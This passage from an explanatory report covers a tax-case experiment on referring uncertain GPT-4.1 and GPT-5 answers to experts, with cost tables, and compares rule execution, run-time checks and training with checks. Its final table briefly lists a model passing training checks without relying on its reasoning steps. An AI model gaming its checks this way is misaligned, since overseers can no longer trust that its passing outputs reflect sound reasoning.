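Jurayj and colleagues tested the third option, referral, on their 100 tax cases. A model translated the facts of each case for use with the hand-written statutes. The system referred a case to a tax expert if the code failed or, in some versions, if two attempts disagreed. The researchers counted each referral as a $270 cost, an overpayment as a cost equal to its full amount, and a large underpayment as a cost equal to 20% of its amount. They assigned no cost to smaller underpayments.

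| Condition for accepting an answer | Right | Wrong | Referred | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, the code runs | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1, two translations agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
| GPT-4.1, translation and direct answer agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |
| GPT-5, the code runs | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5, two translations agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

For GPT-4.1, a second translation removed nearly all the cost of errors. The strictest check left no wrong answers but cost more because it referred over half the cases. For GPT-5, the second translation removed three errors but left the total cost of errors unchanged, so those three seem to have been small underpayments. The extra referrals made the system more expensive. A check's value therefore depends on which errors it catches, as well as how many. With only 100 cases, one large error can change the average considerably.

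### Comparing the three approaches

For risk of bias, the verifier used in training cannot apply its most useful check to a new trial, because the trial has no reference labels. It could still check format and coherence, but catching a wrong label would require another method, such as searching the paper for a supporting quotation or comparing two independent readings.

Training, by contrast, requires the references to exist beforehand. *G3PO* (2026) points out that developers cannot use such step-level rewards on medical questions whose steps are unlabeled.

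| Approach | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run the rules | Encoded rules for the case and facts in a permitted form | A misread or missing fact leads to a wrong decision by valid steps |
| Check at run time | Rules that can detect a violation, and a way to retry or refer | It misses violations of unwritten rules, blocks acceptable actions or refers too many cases |
| Train with the checks | Reference labels or a solver for the training cases, and new training when the rules change | The model learns errors in the references, or passes the checks without relying on its steps |

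A developer can combine these approaches. For risk of bias, the developer could train a model to label the steps, use a program to calculate the rating, and send a trial to a reviewer when two readings give different ratings.
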